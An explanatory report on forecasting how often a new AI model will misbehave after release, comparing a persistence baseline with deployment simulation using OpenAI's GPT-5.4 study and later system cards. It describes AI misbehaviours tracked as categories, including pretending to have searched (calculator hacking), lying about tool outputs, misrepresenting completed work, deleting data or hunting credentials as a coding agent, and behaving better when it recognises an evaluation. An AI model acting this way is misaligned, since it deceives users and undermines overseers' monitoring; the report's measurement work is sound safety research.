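# When the last release's behaviour predicts the next AI model's safety rates better than simulation does

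## What is being predicted, and what does "the same as last time" mean?

Before a developer releases a new AI model, it tries to estimate how often the model will misbehave in ordinary use, for example by writing something hateful or claiming to have finished work it never did. The simplest estimate is the rate it already has for its current model. Forecasters call this a persistence forecast, or a no-change forecast, and commonly use it as the baseline that a more sophisticated method has to beat. Here that method is deployment simulation, which gives the unreleased model the openings of real conversations and counts the misbehaviour in its replies.

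OpenAI compared persistence and simulation on GPT-5.4 Thinking, a reasoning model it released in March 2026. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked twenty kinds of misbehaviour, including hate. The preceding model, GPT-5.2, had produced 17.9 hateful outputs per 100,000 replies, so the persistence forecast for GPT-5.4 was 17.9. The simulation forecast was 25.1, and the rate in real use was 39.0. Both forecasts were too low, though simulation's was closer. Over all twenty categories, however, simulation did not beat persistence on average.

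### What fixes a rate

A deployment safety rate is how often a defined kind of misbehaviour occurs in real use of a released model, usually per 100,000 assistant turns. An assistant turn is one reply by the model, so a rate of 39.0 per 100,000 for hate means about one hateful reply in 2,560. The rate can change even if the model stays the same, because the people measuring it may change what counts as hate, who labels the replies, whose conversations they sample or which dates they cover.

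How well the last rate predicts the next one depends partly on how categories are defined. Williams and colleagues define hate as abusive, demeaning or violent content that targets protected classes. They count abuse of anyone else as harassment, which is more common, at 56.0 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 and 63.4 with GPT-5.4. If they had combined the two categories, and no reply fell under both, the rate would have risen from about 74 to about 102, or 39 per cent, whereas hate alone more than doubled. Persistence would therefore have looked much more accurate on the combined category, even though the models were the same. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), one of the safety reports that the company publishes with its models, did combine hate and harassment in a test built from difficult prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) expanded the list of tracked categories for misbehaviour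 by coding agents inside the company from six to eleven, so the total over the original six can no longer serve as the "last rate" for the new total.

A grader, which is a model with fixed instructions, decides whether a reply shows a given misbehaviour. In the GPT-5.4 study the grader was GPT-5 Thinking, and it labelled only the last reply in each conversation. When behaviour is this rare, even a very good grader can be wrong often enough to matter. If it wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, it adds ten cases per 100,000, more than half of GPT-5.2's hate rate. Such errors also make persistence look more accurate, because they raise both the old rate and the new one. If ten of the 17.9 cases in the old rate and ten of the 39.0 in the new one were false alarms, the real rate would have risen from 7.9 to 29.0, nearly fourfold. This error rate is hypothetical, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System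 Card* (2026) reports a real example of the problem, tracing a poor score on a hate test to requests for translations of hateful text, which the company's policy allows.

A rate also depends on which traffic it covers. The rates of Williams and colleagues cover ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They exclude temporary chats, employees, enterprise customers, conversations with file attachments, the coding product Codex, and all API traffic, so 39.0 may not match the rate for a business that builds its own product on GPT-5.4. Rates also depend on whether they measure the model alone or the whole product around it. The figures in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) count what the model writes before other safeguards step in, and OpenAI expected users to see fewer violations.

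The GPT-5.2 sample runs from 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026, and the GPT-5.4 sample from 12 to 26 March 2026. The "last" rate therefore comes from a period that included Christmas and ended nearly five weeks before GPT-5.4 came out.

OpenAI's own publications show how far such changes can shift a rate. In the March system card, OpenAI put the share of GPT-5.2 outputs free of hate at 99.9729 per cent, which is 27.1 hateful outputs per 100,000. Three months later the figure for the same model was 17.9. OpenAI had warned in the card that its traffic, processing and grading all change over time. Its harassment forecasts fell more than sixfold, from about 56 per 100,000 turns (0.056 per cent) for GPT-5.5 to 8.6 for its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, yet when it simulated both models with the same new pipeline it found no significant change in harassment. It had changed the pipeline so much between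 the two forecasts that it declared the GPT-5.5 production rates not comparable with its earlier estimates. The quality of a persistence forecast depends on how closely the old measurement matches the new one, so forecasters should run the same grader over both periods instead of copying the old number from a report.

### Which "last time"?

Even with the measurement settled, "the same as last time" is ambiguous. Williams and colleagues used the previous model's average over the sampled stretch of its deployment, which is 17.9 for hate. This version uses the most data about the previous model, and "persistence" refers to it in the rest of this report unless otherwise noted.

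A developer could instead use only the latest weeks, because rates change while a model is deployed. Williams and colleagues found that the rate for the median category varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although for the categories that moved most, the change of model mattered more. Some of the variation within a deployment must be chance, since a single week contains fewer cases. Some of it comes from the developer, which rewrites the model's standing instructions and makes other adjustments after release. If such a change halved a rate in January, an average that starts in December would include data from before the change and overstate the current rate. But using only recent weeks means a smaller sample. At a rate of 17.9 per 100,000, a sample of 200,000 turns contains about 36 hateful replies, and a sample of 50,000 contains about nine.

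The developer could also average over several past models, on the theory that rates vary around a long-run level and the latest one may have been low by chance. The hate rates before GPT-5.4 were 11.4 for GPT-5, 38.0 for GPT-5.1 and 17.8 for GPT-5.2 (17.9 after a small correction explained below). Their mean, 22.4, is a better forecast here than ordinary persistence, though still worse than simulation. The rate from two models back, 38.0, would have been almost perfect, but that is little reason to recommend using it. With enough versions of the naive forecast to choose from, one will nearly always look very accurate afterwards, so whoever runs the comparison has to name the version before seeing the outcome.

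### Counting noise, and the trouble with zero

A measured rate is an estimate from a sample, and for rare behaviour the estimate is rough. Suppose a grader finds 4 cases in 100,000 turns. Counts of rare, independent events vary by about the square root of their expected number, here about 2, so 4 observed cases are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to about 10 per 100,000 (a 95 per cent interval). Even if the true rate is exactly 4 per 100,000 and the next model is no different, a fresh sample of 100,000 turns will contain 2 cases or fewer, or 8 or more, nearly three times in ten. A forecaster who correctly predicted that the rate would stay at 4 would then seem to be wrong by a factor of two or more. With 400 cases instead of 4, the variation is about 20, or 5 per cent, and the problem nearly disappears.

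A sample can reliably detect only behaviours above some frequency. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, point out that a behaviour needs a true rate of about 3 per 100,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit for its own experiments at one in 200,000 messages. Larger samples lower the limit but do not remove it, and neither persistence nor simulation can usefully estimate the rate of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations.

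A count of zero causes a problem of its own. In the March system card, OpenAI reported GPT-5.2 as 100.0000 per cent free of extremist content. Taken literally, the persistence forecast is then that extremist content will never occur, and a single case from the next model makes the forecast infinitely wrong as a ratio. Williams and colleagues avoid this with a standard correction known as Jeffreys smoothing. Where a grader finds K cases in N turns, they replace the raw rate K/N with

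(K + 1/2) / (N + 1).

The effect is the same as adding half a case and half a clean reply to the sample. With 100,000 turns, zero cases become a rate of 0.5 per 100,000, 4 cases become 4.5, and 400 become 400.5, so the correction makes a large difference only when the count is very small. Laplace's older rule adds a whole case and a whole clean reply, which turns the same zero into 1.0 per 100,000. If the next model shows a rate of 4.6 per 100,000, the forecast was wrong by a factor of about 9 under Jeffreys' rule and less than 5 under Laplace's. A large ratio therefore means little in a category where the old count was zero or one.

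### Scoring a forecast

Misbehaviour rates vary widely between categories. In the smoothed GPT-5.2 figures, the rate is 0.9 per 100,000 for extremism and 267.7 for fabricated facts, where the model presents something as true while its own reasoning indicates that it is not. An estimate that is 4 per 100,000 too high would matter little for fabricated facts, but for extremism it would be more than five times the true rate. Williams and colleagues therefore mostly compare rates as ratios. They worry about estimates so far off, in proportion, that they change how much of a given harm the developer should expect.

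Their usual measure, here called factor error, is the larger of the forecast and the outcome divided by the smaller. A perfect forecast scores 1. For hate, persistence has a factor error of 39.0/17.9, or 2.2, and simulation has one of 39.0/25.1, or 1.6. The measure treats overestimates and underestimates alike. If the true rate is 10, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 both have a factor error of 1.5. A developer who fears underestimates more than overestimates may not want this symmetry.

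Factor error takes no account of how many cases lie behind a rate, so the team used another score for its formal tests, the negative log-likelihood or NLL. It expresses how surprising the observed counts are if the forecast is correct. For a forecast rate p, with K cases in N turns,

NLL = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)],

and lower is better. Over many samples, the forecast that earns the lowest average score is the true rate, so a forecaster gains nothing by shading the number up or down.

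For hate, scaled to 100,000 turns with 39 cases among them, the persistence forecast scores 354.4 and the simulation forecast 348.4. A forecaster who knew the true rate would have scored 345.1, because even the right rate leaves it uncertain which replies will be hateful. The totals mean little by themselves, but the gap of 6.0 between the two forecasts means that the observed count was about 400 times (e to the power 6) more probable under the simulation's rate of 25.1 than under persistence's rate of 17.9.

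| Forecast of GPT-5.4's hate rate | Per 100,000 turns | Factor error | NLL above the best possible, per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2's average (persistence) | 17.9 | 2.2 | 9.3 |
| Mean of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | 22.4 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| Deployment simulation | 25.1 | 1.6 | 3.3 |

On hate, factor error and NLL rank the methods in the same order, but the two scores can disagree when comparing categories. Persistence had a larger factor error on extremism than on hate, 5.1 against 2.2, because the extremism rate rose from 0.9 to 4.6. Its excess NLL was smaller on extremism, about 3.8 against 9.3, because there were so few cases. An average of NLL over twenty categories therefore depends heavily on the common ones, and a method can do better in most categories but still have a worse average.

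### Why forecast something that can soon be counted?

A developer can delay a release, retrain the model or add a filter before any hateful replies reach users, but it has to decide whether to do so before it has any usage data for the new model. The real hate rate for GPT-5.4 was measured from seven to twenty-one days after release. If a product handles 100 million turns in the first three weeks, the difference between 17.9 and 39.0 per 100,000 is about 21,000 additional hateful replies. OpenAI reports that it has already used what it learned from simulation in choosing safeguards and in deployment decisions. The GPT-5.4 card describes the forecasts mainly as a check for regressions, and OpenAI would have investigated further if they had predicted a larger deterioration.

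Persistence always forecasts no change, so it can never give a developer a reason to hold back a release, however small its average error. Simulation can provide a warning, although in this case it did not do so in time. The forecast of 25.1 comes from an improved version of the pipeline, which the team froze in April 2026, after the release but before any team member had looked at the outcomes. In the figures OpenAI published on release day, hate fell from 27.1 to 20.1.

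## How does a simulated deployment produce a forecast, and where does its error come from?

A simulated rate depends on both the model and the pipeline that replays the conversations. This is why OpenAI's forecast for hate changed between March and April even though GPT-5.4 did not. The pipeline caused the largest errors in the GPT-5.4 study.

### Five steps from old conversations to a new rate

Williams and colleagues begin by picking user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, giving every eligible message the same chance. For each one, they keep the conversation up to and including that message, called the prefix, and discard the rest. If someone sent GPT-5.2 four messages and the third is picked, the prefix contains the first two messages with their replies, followed by the third message without its reply.

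In the second step, the candidate model writes the next reply in a setting as close to the real product as the developer can make it. The simulation ends after that reply, so it cannot capture a user who pushes back on a refusal, or who learns over a few weeks what the new model will allow. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

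They write X → Y for a simulation in which model X produces the replies and the prefixes come from model Y's traffic. The forecast for GPT-5.4 is therefore 5.4 → 5.2, meaning GPT-5.4 answering people who had been talking to GPT-5.2. (The arrow is easy to read backwards.) For a category of misbehaviour c, r_c(X → Y) is its rate in the simulated replies and r_c(X) is its rate once X is in real use. The forecast sets one equal to the other:

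r_c(X) ≈ r_c(X → Y).

The formula contains no trend and no fitted coefficients.

The third step is an audit, in which an automated system searches the simulated replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer does not yet track. Persistence cannot do this, because a new kind of misbehaviour has no previous rate. The main evidence that the audit works comes from calculator hacking, a misbehaviour that appeared with GPT-5.1, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues audited a simulated deployment retrospectively and found that the audit would have caught this before release.

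Fourth, the developer adds any new categories to the list, freezes the grader's instructions for each, and counts the cases in each category. Freezing the instructions prevents the developer from adjusting them later to make the forecast look good.

In the last step, after release, the developer runs the same graders on the new model's real traffic. Williams and colleagues ask how close the forecast rates were, whether each forecast got the direction right, and whether the list missed anything important. To check for missed types of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, they audited real conversations from a sample of about 700,000 and found no new ones. A type that occurs at 2.9 per 100,000 should produce about 20 cases in that sample, and would almost certainly produce at least ten. They assumed that the audit never misses a type with ten or more cases. That assumption has little support, because it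 rests on a single example, calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

### Separating the two sources of error

The forecast can fail because the simulated setting differs from the real product, or because the old conversations differ from the ones the new model will have. Williams and colleagues call these environment fidelity error and prefix fidelity error.

A simulation can differ from deployment in mundane ways, such as running the model through different software or giving it a web search that returns different results. Privacy measures can also introduce error. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI suspected that removing identifying details from conversations was causing false positives for fabricated facts, possibly to different degrees for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

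Prefixes go out of date as seasons, news and product features change what people ask. They also contain the old model's replies, so in a long conversation GPT-5.4 has to continue from GPT-5.2 replies that GPT-5.4 might never have written.

To separate the two errors, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after release, 5.4 → 5.4, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own traffic. With the right model and the right conversations, a gap between this rate and the real one points to the environment, apart from sampling noise. The gap between 5.4 → 5.4 and 5.4 → 5.2 points to the prefixes, because the model and the environment are the same in both. As ratios, the two multiply to give the whole error:

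r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)].

The first bracket is the environment's contribution and the second is the prefixes'. The two can cancel. If a poor environment halved the rate of some behaviour and outdated prefixes doubled it, the forecast would be exactly right by luck, so one accurate forecast is weak evidence of a faithful simulation. The split also leaves out the grader's mistakes, because the same grader labels all three sets of replies and the simulation forecasts the rate this grader will measure.

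For GPT-5.4, the environment accounted for most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues calculate that with a perfect environment, the worst forecast in any of the twenty categories would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5, whereas the worst actual forecast was wrong by a factor of 21. Across the three GPT-5-series models it forecast, OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 and extreme errors roughly ten times that. The team suspects the main cause was that it sampled through a different pipeline from the one that serves real users, which it has since corrected.

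This is fairly good news for simulation, because a developer can measure environment error before a release. It only has to replay the current model on the current model's own traffic and compare the result with the real rate. OpenAI did so with GPT-5.5 when preparing the GPT-5.6 card, after the pipeline had changed a good deal. The median error was 1.2 for disallowed content such as hate and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as deception. Most of the gaps for disallowed content were no larger than chance would produce, but several of those for misaligned behaviour were. (Whether a developer should use such gaps to correct its forecasts is a question for a later section.)

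Prefix error is harder to check in advance, since the new model has no conversations of its own. A test with older conversations gives one indication of its size. Williams and colleagues replaced recent ChatGPT prefixes with ones from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, and the average factor error rose from 1.75 to 2.44. That increase is modest for conversations two or three years old, though chat changes more slowly than some uses of AI. The researchers warn against assuming that simulation would remain accurate if a new model could suddenly do things its predecessor could not. They also came to think they should have drawn their prefixes from the latest weeks of GPT-5.2's deployment instead of from the whole sampling window.

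### Calculator hacking: 1.7 forecast, 35.2 observed

The 21-fold error was for calculator hacking. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so a developer who relied on the simulation would have expected the rate to fall by more than a factor of six, but it more than tripled.

Chance cannot explain a gap this wide. In 200,000 simulated turns, about the size of the GPT-5.2 sample, a true rate of 35.2 per 100,000 turns would produce around 70 cases, while the forecast of 1.7 corresponds to about three.

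Outdated prefixes cannot explain the 21-fold error either, because prefix error was at most a factor of about 2.5 in any category. The environment must therefore account for a factor of at least 21/2.5, or about 8. Even if OpenAI had obtained GPT-5.4's real conversations in advance, its simulation would have found at most about 4 cases per 100,000, while real use produced 35.

This may be because a model can misuse a browser tool only if it has one, and how often it does so may depend on how the product describes the tool and what the tool returns. A hateful reply needs only text, and the simulation's forecast for hate was wrong by a factor of 1.6. But dependence on tools doesn't fully explain the error. For lying about tools, where the model misstates or invents a tool's output, the forecast was 198.2 and the outcome was 206.8, which made it one of the most accurate of the twenty forecasts.

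Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current pipeline. Even if large errors are rare, they make accurate forecasts harder to trust. If simulation predicts that some misbehaviour will become ten times as common, the developer has to work out whether the model or the pipeline is responsible, and may have only days to do so. The same doubt applies to reassuring results. OpenAI saw no calculator hacking when it simulated GPT-5.6 Sol with the reworked pipeline. That result may well be correct, but the earlier pipeline missed about 95 per cent of cases in this category.

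### Simulating the tools

Tool calls are much harder to simulate for coding agents. An agent such as Codex reads files, runs commands and edits code, and one task can involve hundreds of tool calls whose results depend on the state of many machines at that moment. A developer can rarely restore that state exactly. The developer could let the unreleased model work on live systems instead, but the model might then delete data or leak secrets, which is the kind of harm the developer is trying to forecast.

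Williams and colleagues instead use a second language model to simulate the tools. When the candidate issues a command, this tool simulator writes the output that the command would have produced. They tested this on about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI employees, with GPT-5.5 as the candidate, GPT-5.4 as the tool simulator and prefixes from GPT-5.4's traffic.

The tool simulator can consult the original run, so a candidate that issues the same command as GPT-5.4 gets the same result. It also has an isolated container with a copy of the code as it stood at the time, where it can run commands that need no outside connection. It can search a database of past tool calls and their outputs, and read from network services without changing anything on them. The original run is useful partly because it preserves breakdowns, such as a service that was briefly offline, and unexpected tool failures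 often lead models to misbehave. The run helps less when the candidate takes a very different route from GPT-5.4, even though a model that behaves very differently is the one a developer most needs to forecast.

A judge built on GPT-5.4 tested how realistic the simulations were. It received a prefix and two continuations in random order, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. If it could not tell them apart, it would pick the simulated one half the time. It did so in 11.6 per cent of cases at first, and in 49.5 per cent once the tool simulator had all its aids.

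That is a large improvement, but it shows only that this judge could no longer tell the difference. The team had spent eight rounds alternately refining the instructions for the tool simulator and for the judge, so the result may partly reflect tuning the simulator to this one judge. The test also mostly measures ordinary runs. Severe misbehaviour occurs in fewer than one task in 500, often when something blocks the agent's way, so a tool simulator could be convincing almost everywhere else and still get those moments wrong.

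Comparing rates of misbehaviour is a more direct check. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4 on its own Codex traffic, the simulated rates fell just about within the error bars of the real ones. A later simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously objectionable actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored Sol's use inside the company. This supports the method, although some of the prefixes came from an almost finished version of Sol, which gave the simulation an advantage that an ordinary forecast lacks.

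### Evaluation awareness

If the model recognises a simulation as a test and behaves better than it would in use, the forecast rate of misbehaviour will be too low. OpenAI reports that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests.

Real conversations ought to contain few clues that anyone is running a test. To check this, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 real conversations, simulated ones and conventional tests, and asked it to classify each as ordinary use or an evaluation. They also had monitors read the reasoning GPT-5.2 had written while producing the replies. One monitor looked for explicit statements that the model was in an alignment evaluation. Another looked for metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone would grade or oversee the model's work.

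| Measure, for GPT-5.2 | Real use | Simulation | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment evaluation | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming in the reasoning | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

By all three measures, simulation looks much more like real use than a conventional test does. The real conversations that GPT-5.2 misclassified as tests mostly came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

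The comparison was a fairly easy one, however, because GPT-5.2 was answering prefixes from its own traffic, so the earlier replies in each conversation were its own. In an actual forecast, those replies come from another model, which might reveal to the candidate that the conversation is simulated. The GPT-5.4 forecasts offer some reassurance. One of the twenty categories was reasoning in which the model mentions that it is in an evaluation. Simulation predicted 2.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and real use produced 2.2. If GPT-5.4 had often noticed that the conversations were replays, the predicted rate should have been far higher.

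### The GPT-6 Astra simulation

For the GPT-6 Astra card, published in September 2026, OpenAI simulated the model's deployment as a coding agent inside the company. It had both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, complete the final turn of each of 54,218 past Codex tasks. A monitor then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Level 4, which neither model reached, is an action that forms part of a broader misaligned plan.

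Astra received 34 flags at level 3 (0.063 per cent of tasks) and Sol received 73 (0.135 per cent). With counts this large, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Milder misbehaviour also fell, from 19.46 per cent of tasks with Sol to 13.62 per cent with Astra, although Astra searched for credentials more often. Taken at face value, these rates give a forecast that severe misbehaviour in internal coding work will fall by about half.

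In 9.6 per cent of tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated. The figure was 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent for the original traffic, which came from several models. Astra and Sol had the same tasks and the same kind of simulated tools, so the gap between them probably reflects a difference between the models. The gap between Astra and the original traffic is harder to interpret, because Astra may mention evaluations often wherever it works, or it may have noticed something artificial about the simulation. Data from Astra's own real traffic would help to settle this, but it is available only after deployment.

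OpenAI puts more weight on the realism test, because the original traffic came from a mix of models. The judge, this time GPT-5.6 Sol, picked Astra's simulated run as the real one 42.6 per cent of the time, so it did somewhat better than guessing. In July, with Sol also as the judge, Sol's own simulated runs were picked 42 per cent of the time, so the simulation had apparently become no less convincing. The test is still an indirect measure of awareness, because it measures how well Sol can compare two finished runs, while the concern is what Astra infers as it works.

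OpenAI also repeated the comparison using only tasks in which neither model had mentioned being evaluated. Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer level-3 flags than Sol, so stated awareness of being evaluated is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. The comparison doesn't show how Astra would have behaved on the excluded tasks.

A rough calculation shows how much that could matter. Astra mentioned being evaluated in about 5,200 tasks. If it behaved perfectly in all of them, its 34 flags all came from the other 49,000. If the 5,200 were otherwise typical, Astra would have received three or four more flags on them without that awareness, and the forecast would be about 10 per cent too low. But suspicion may arise mostly in tasks with a tempting shortcut or an odd restriction. If those 5,200 tasks were ten times as likely as the rest to provoke severe misbehaviour, Astra would have received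 about 36 more flags, for a total of 70, and would have lost nearly all of its advantage over Sol.

The published figures do not show that the second case is true, and awareness could push the error the other way if a model takes more risks because it believes nothing real is at stake. The range is still wide enough to change how a developer should read the forecast. OpenAI compares one simulation with another partly so that flaws in the pipeline affect both models and largely cancel out, but awareness does not cancel when one model shows it more than three times as often as the other. Monitors also cannot detect awareness if a model recognises a test without writing that down, and Williams and colleagues caution that future models may reveal less in their reasoning. The previous model's measured rate avoids this problem because it comes from real use.

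## Has simulation beaten the previous release's rate?

Simulation has not beaten the previous release's rate on average. In OpenAI's GPT-5.4 test, simulation gave the closer forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but the previous release's rate had a slightly better average score. The gap was too small to show that either method is better. Simulation was usually more accurate than the previous rate where the rate had changed a lot, but did worse where it had barely moved. How the two methods compared also varied from one release to another.

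### The GPT-5.4 test

Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts, hypotheses and scoring rule on the Open Science Framework, a public site where researchers can record their plans before seeing the results. Their main hypothesis, H1, was that the simulation forecasts would be more accurate than GPT-5.2's measured rates.

The measured outcomes come from a sample of about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, in which even the rarest of the twenty categories, at 2.2 per 100,000 turns, should appear about 15 times. The persistence forecasts came from about 200,000 conversations, so GPT-5.2's rate for extremism is based on only one or two cases.

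For each category, the team calculated the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of both forecasts and subtracted persistence's score from simulation's, so a negative difference means simulation did better. Hypothesis H1 was that the average difference across the twenty categories would be negative. It was +3.2 per 100,000 turns, which means persistence did slightly better on average.

The team used a sign-flip test to judge whether chance could explain the result. If the two methods were equally good, each of the twenty differences would be equally likely to favour either method. The team therefore kept the sizes of the differences and tried every combination of plus and minus signs, a little over a million in all. In 66 per cent of the combinations, simulation did at least as well as it had in the actual results (p = 0.66). The usual standard for supporting H1 would be a figure below 5 per cent.

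The same test run in the opposite direction would give about 0.34, so it doesn't show that persistence is better either. Winning 11 of 20 categories is also weak evidence, because 20 tosses of a fair coin would give 11 or more heads about 41 per cent of the time.

The table lists all twenty categories, with rates per 100,000 turns. In the last column, a plus sign means persistence scored better and a minus sign means simulation did.

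| Category | GPT-5.4 in real use | Simulation | Persistence | NLL difference per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 | +99.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 | +57.0 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 246.8 | 339.0 | 244.0 | +13.8 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 | +7.6 |
| Claimed real-world experiences | 34.5 | 15.4 | 49.0 | +6.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 32.1 | 10.6 | 12.6 | +3.4 |
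| Misrepresented work completion | 259.1 | 281.2 | 256.0 | +0.9 |
| Mental health | 5.2 | 3.1 | 3.5 | +0.2 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 5.5 | 5.1 | +0.1 |
| Violence | 13.7 | 11.5 | 11.4 | −0.01 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 13.3 | −0.1 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 7.9 | 7.2 | −0.4 |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 88.7 | −0.8 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | −1.4 |
| Claimed background work | 8.3 | 12.1 | 16.0 | −1.6 |
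| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 | −1.9 |
| Evaluation awareness | 2.2 | 2.7 | 10.3 | −4.7 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 | −6.0 |
| Confirmation hacking | 17.6 | 22.6 | 45.0 | −10.3 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 | −97.4 |

"Emotional reliance" means encouraging a harmful dependence on the model. "Mental health" covers replies that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. "Confirmation hacking" means asking needless questions instead of doing the task.

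### Three categories dominate the score

Fabricated facts, lying about tools and calculator hacking account for 81 per cent of the sum of absolute values in the last column. Across the other seventeen categories, wins and losses almost cancel, leaving persistence ahead by about 5 in total.

This happens because NLL gives more weight to common misbehaviour. Simulation's forecast for fabricated facts was too low by a factor of 2.5, which put its score about 104 above the best possible. Its forecast for extremism was too low by a larger factor, 3.5, but that put its score only 2.5 above the best possible because extremism is so rare.

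The overall result therefore depends on which common categories are on the list. Removing the fabricated facts category would have given simulation the better average, by 1.8 per 100,000 turns, while removing lying about tools would have widened persistence's lead from 3.2 to 8.5. OpenAI chose the twenty categories because it was already tracking them.

The weighting suits a developer who wants to predict the total number of bad replies. But NLL ignores severity, so one fabricated fact has the same weight as one piece of sexual content involving a minor. Fabricated facts, the category with the largest effect, is also one of the harder categories to measure. OpenAI noted in the GPT-5.6 card that its grader for fabricated facts has lower precision, so more of its flags are false alarms.

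Because three categories dominated the result, the test also had little chance of detecting a real advantage. Even if simulation had won all three by margins as large as the actual ones, with the other seventeen unchanged, the p-value would have been about 0.07, because one in eight of the sign combinations gives all three to simulation. The failure to support H1 is therefore weak evidence that simulation has no advantage, but it does show that any advantage for GPT-5.4 was not large and consistent across the common categories.

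### The result changed twice before publication

Williams and colleagues report H1 at three stages of their analysis, all scored in the same way.

| Stage | Categories simulation won | Average NLL difference per 100,000 turns | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March: first registered forecasts | 11 of 20 | +4.8 | 0.64 |
| 20 April: forecasts from the improved pipeline | 12 of 20 | −7.8 | 0.20 |
| Final: corrected inputs | 11 of 20 | +3.2 | 0.66 |

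The team registered new forecasts in April, still without having looked at the outcomes. It did not change the categories, the measurement period, the hypotheses or the scoring rule. At that stage simulation had the better average for the first time, but chance could easily have produced a lead that small.

After seeing the outcomes, the team discovered that it had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 turns, when the measured rate was 267.7. GPT-5.4's actual rate was 322.3, so the mistake made persistence look too low by a factor of 4.4, when it was too low by a factor of 1.2.

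This single entry accounts for the whole change between the last two stages. Simulation beat persistence on fabricated facts by about 121 per 100,000 turns with the wrong rate, but lost by about 100 with the right one. Divided across twenty categories, that swing of 221 moves the average by 11, from −7.8 to +3.2.

The correction was made after the outcomes were known, but there is less reason than usual to suspect that the researchers looked for errors that hurt them and stopped when they liked the answer. The correction went against their own method, and replacing a mistyped rate with the measured one leaves little room for judgement. H1 also failed at every stage, including the one where the mistake helped simulation. The mistake is still a warning to anyone who uses persistence as a baseline, because the forecast is only a copied number, and one copying error in a common category was enough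 to reverse the average result.

### Typical errors were almost the same

Simulation and persistence are also nearly level on factor error, a reasonable alternative to NLL. The rates in the table of twenty categories give a median factor error of 1.47 for simulation and 1.53 for persistence, and a geometric mean of 1.75 for simulation and 1.80 for persistence.

OpenAI announced a median error of 1.5 for simulation across sixty forecasts, twenty for each of three releases. That seems good for events that may occur a few times in 100,000 replies, but for GPT-5.4, a developer could have achieved almost the same median error by copying the GPT-5.2 rates without running any simulation.

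Williams and colleagues also report a headline correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates, measured on a logarithmic scale over the sixty forecasts. This figure has the same weakness. For GPT-5.4 alone, the rounded rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for persistence. Both are high mainly because fabricated facts are always common and extremism is always rare. A forecast can get that ordering right without predicting how the new model differs from the old one.

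The methods differ more in their large errors. Simulation was within a factor of two in 15 categories and persistence in 13, but simulation's worst error was a factor of 21, for calculator hacking, while persistence's worst was a factor of 5.1, for extremism, where it had almost no data. Leaving out calculator hacking would cut simulation's geometric mean error to 1.53 and persistence's only to 1.75. That would be an unfair way to score the test, since nobody knew beforehand which category to leave out, but it gives an idea of how much simulation could improve if OpenAI fixed that one fault.

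### Simulation did better where rates changed

Eleven of the twenty rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For eight of those eleven, simulation came closer to GPT-5.4's actual rate than GPT-5.2's rate did. Simulation was closer for only three of the nine rates that changed less.

Part of this pattern is unavoidable. Persistence forecasts no change, so its factor error is the size of the change. For concealed uncertainty, the rate went from 244.0 to 246.8, and no other method had much chance of doing better. Grouping categories by how much they changed also uses information that nobody had before the release. (A later section considers whether that makes the comparison unfair.)

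Williams and colleagues offer two explanations for the overall result. GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, and they think their pipeline has a fixed bias, which matters most where the true rate hardly changed.

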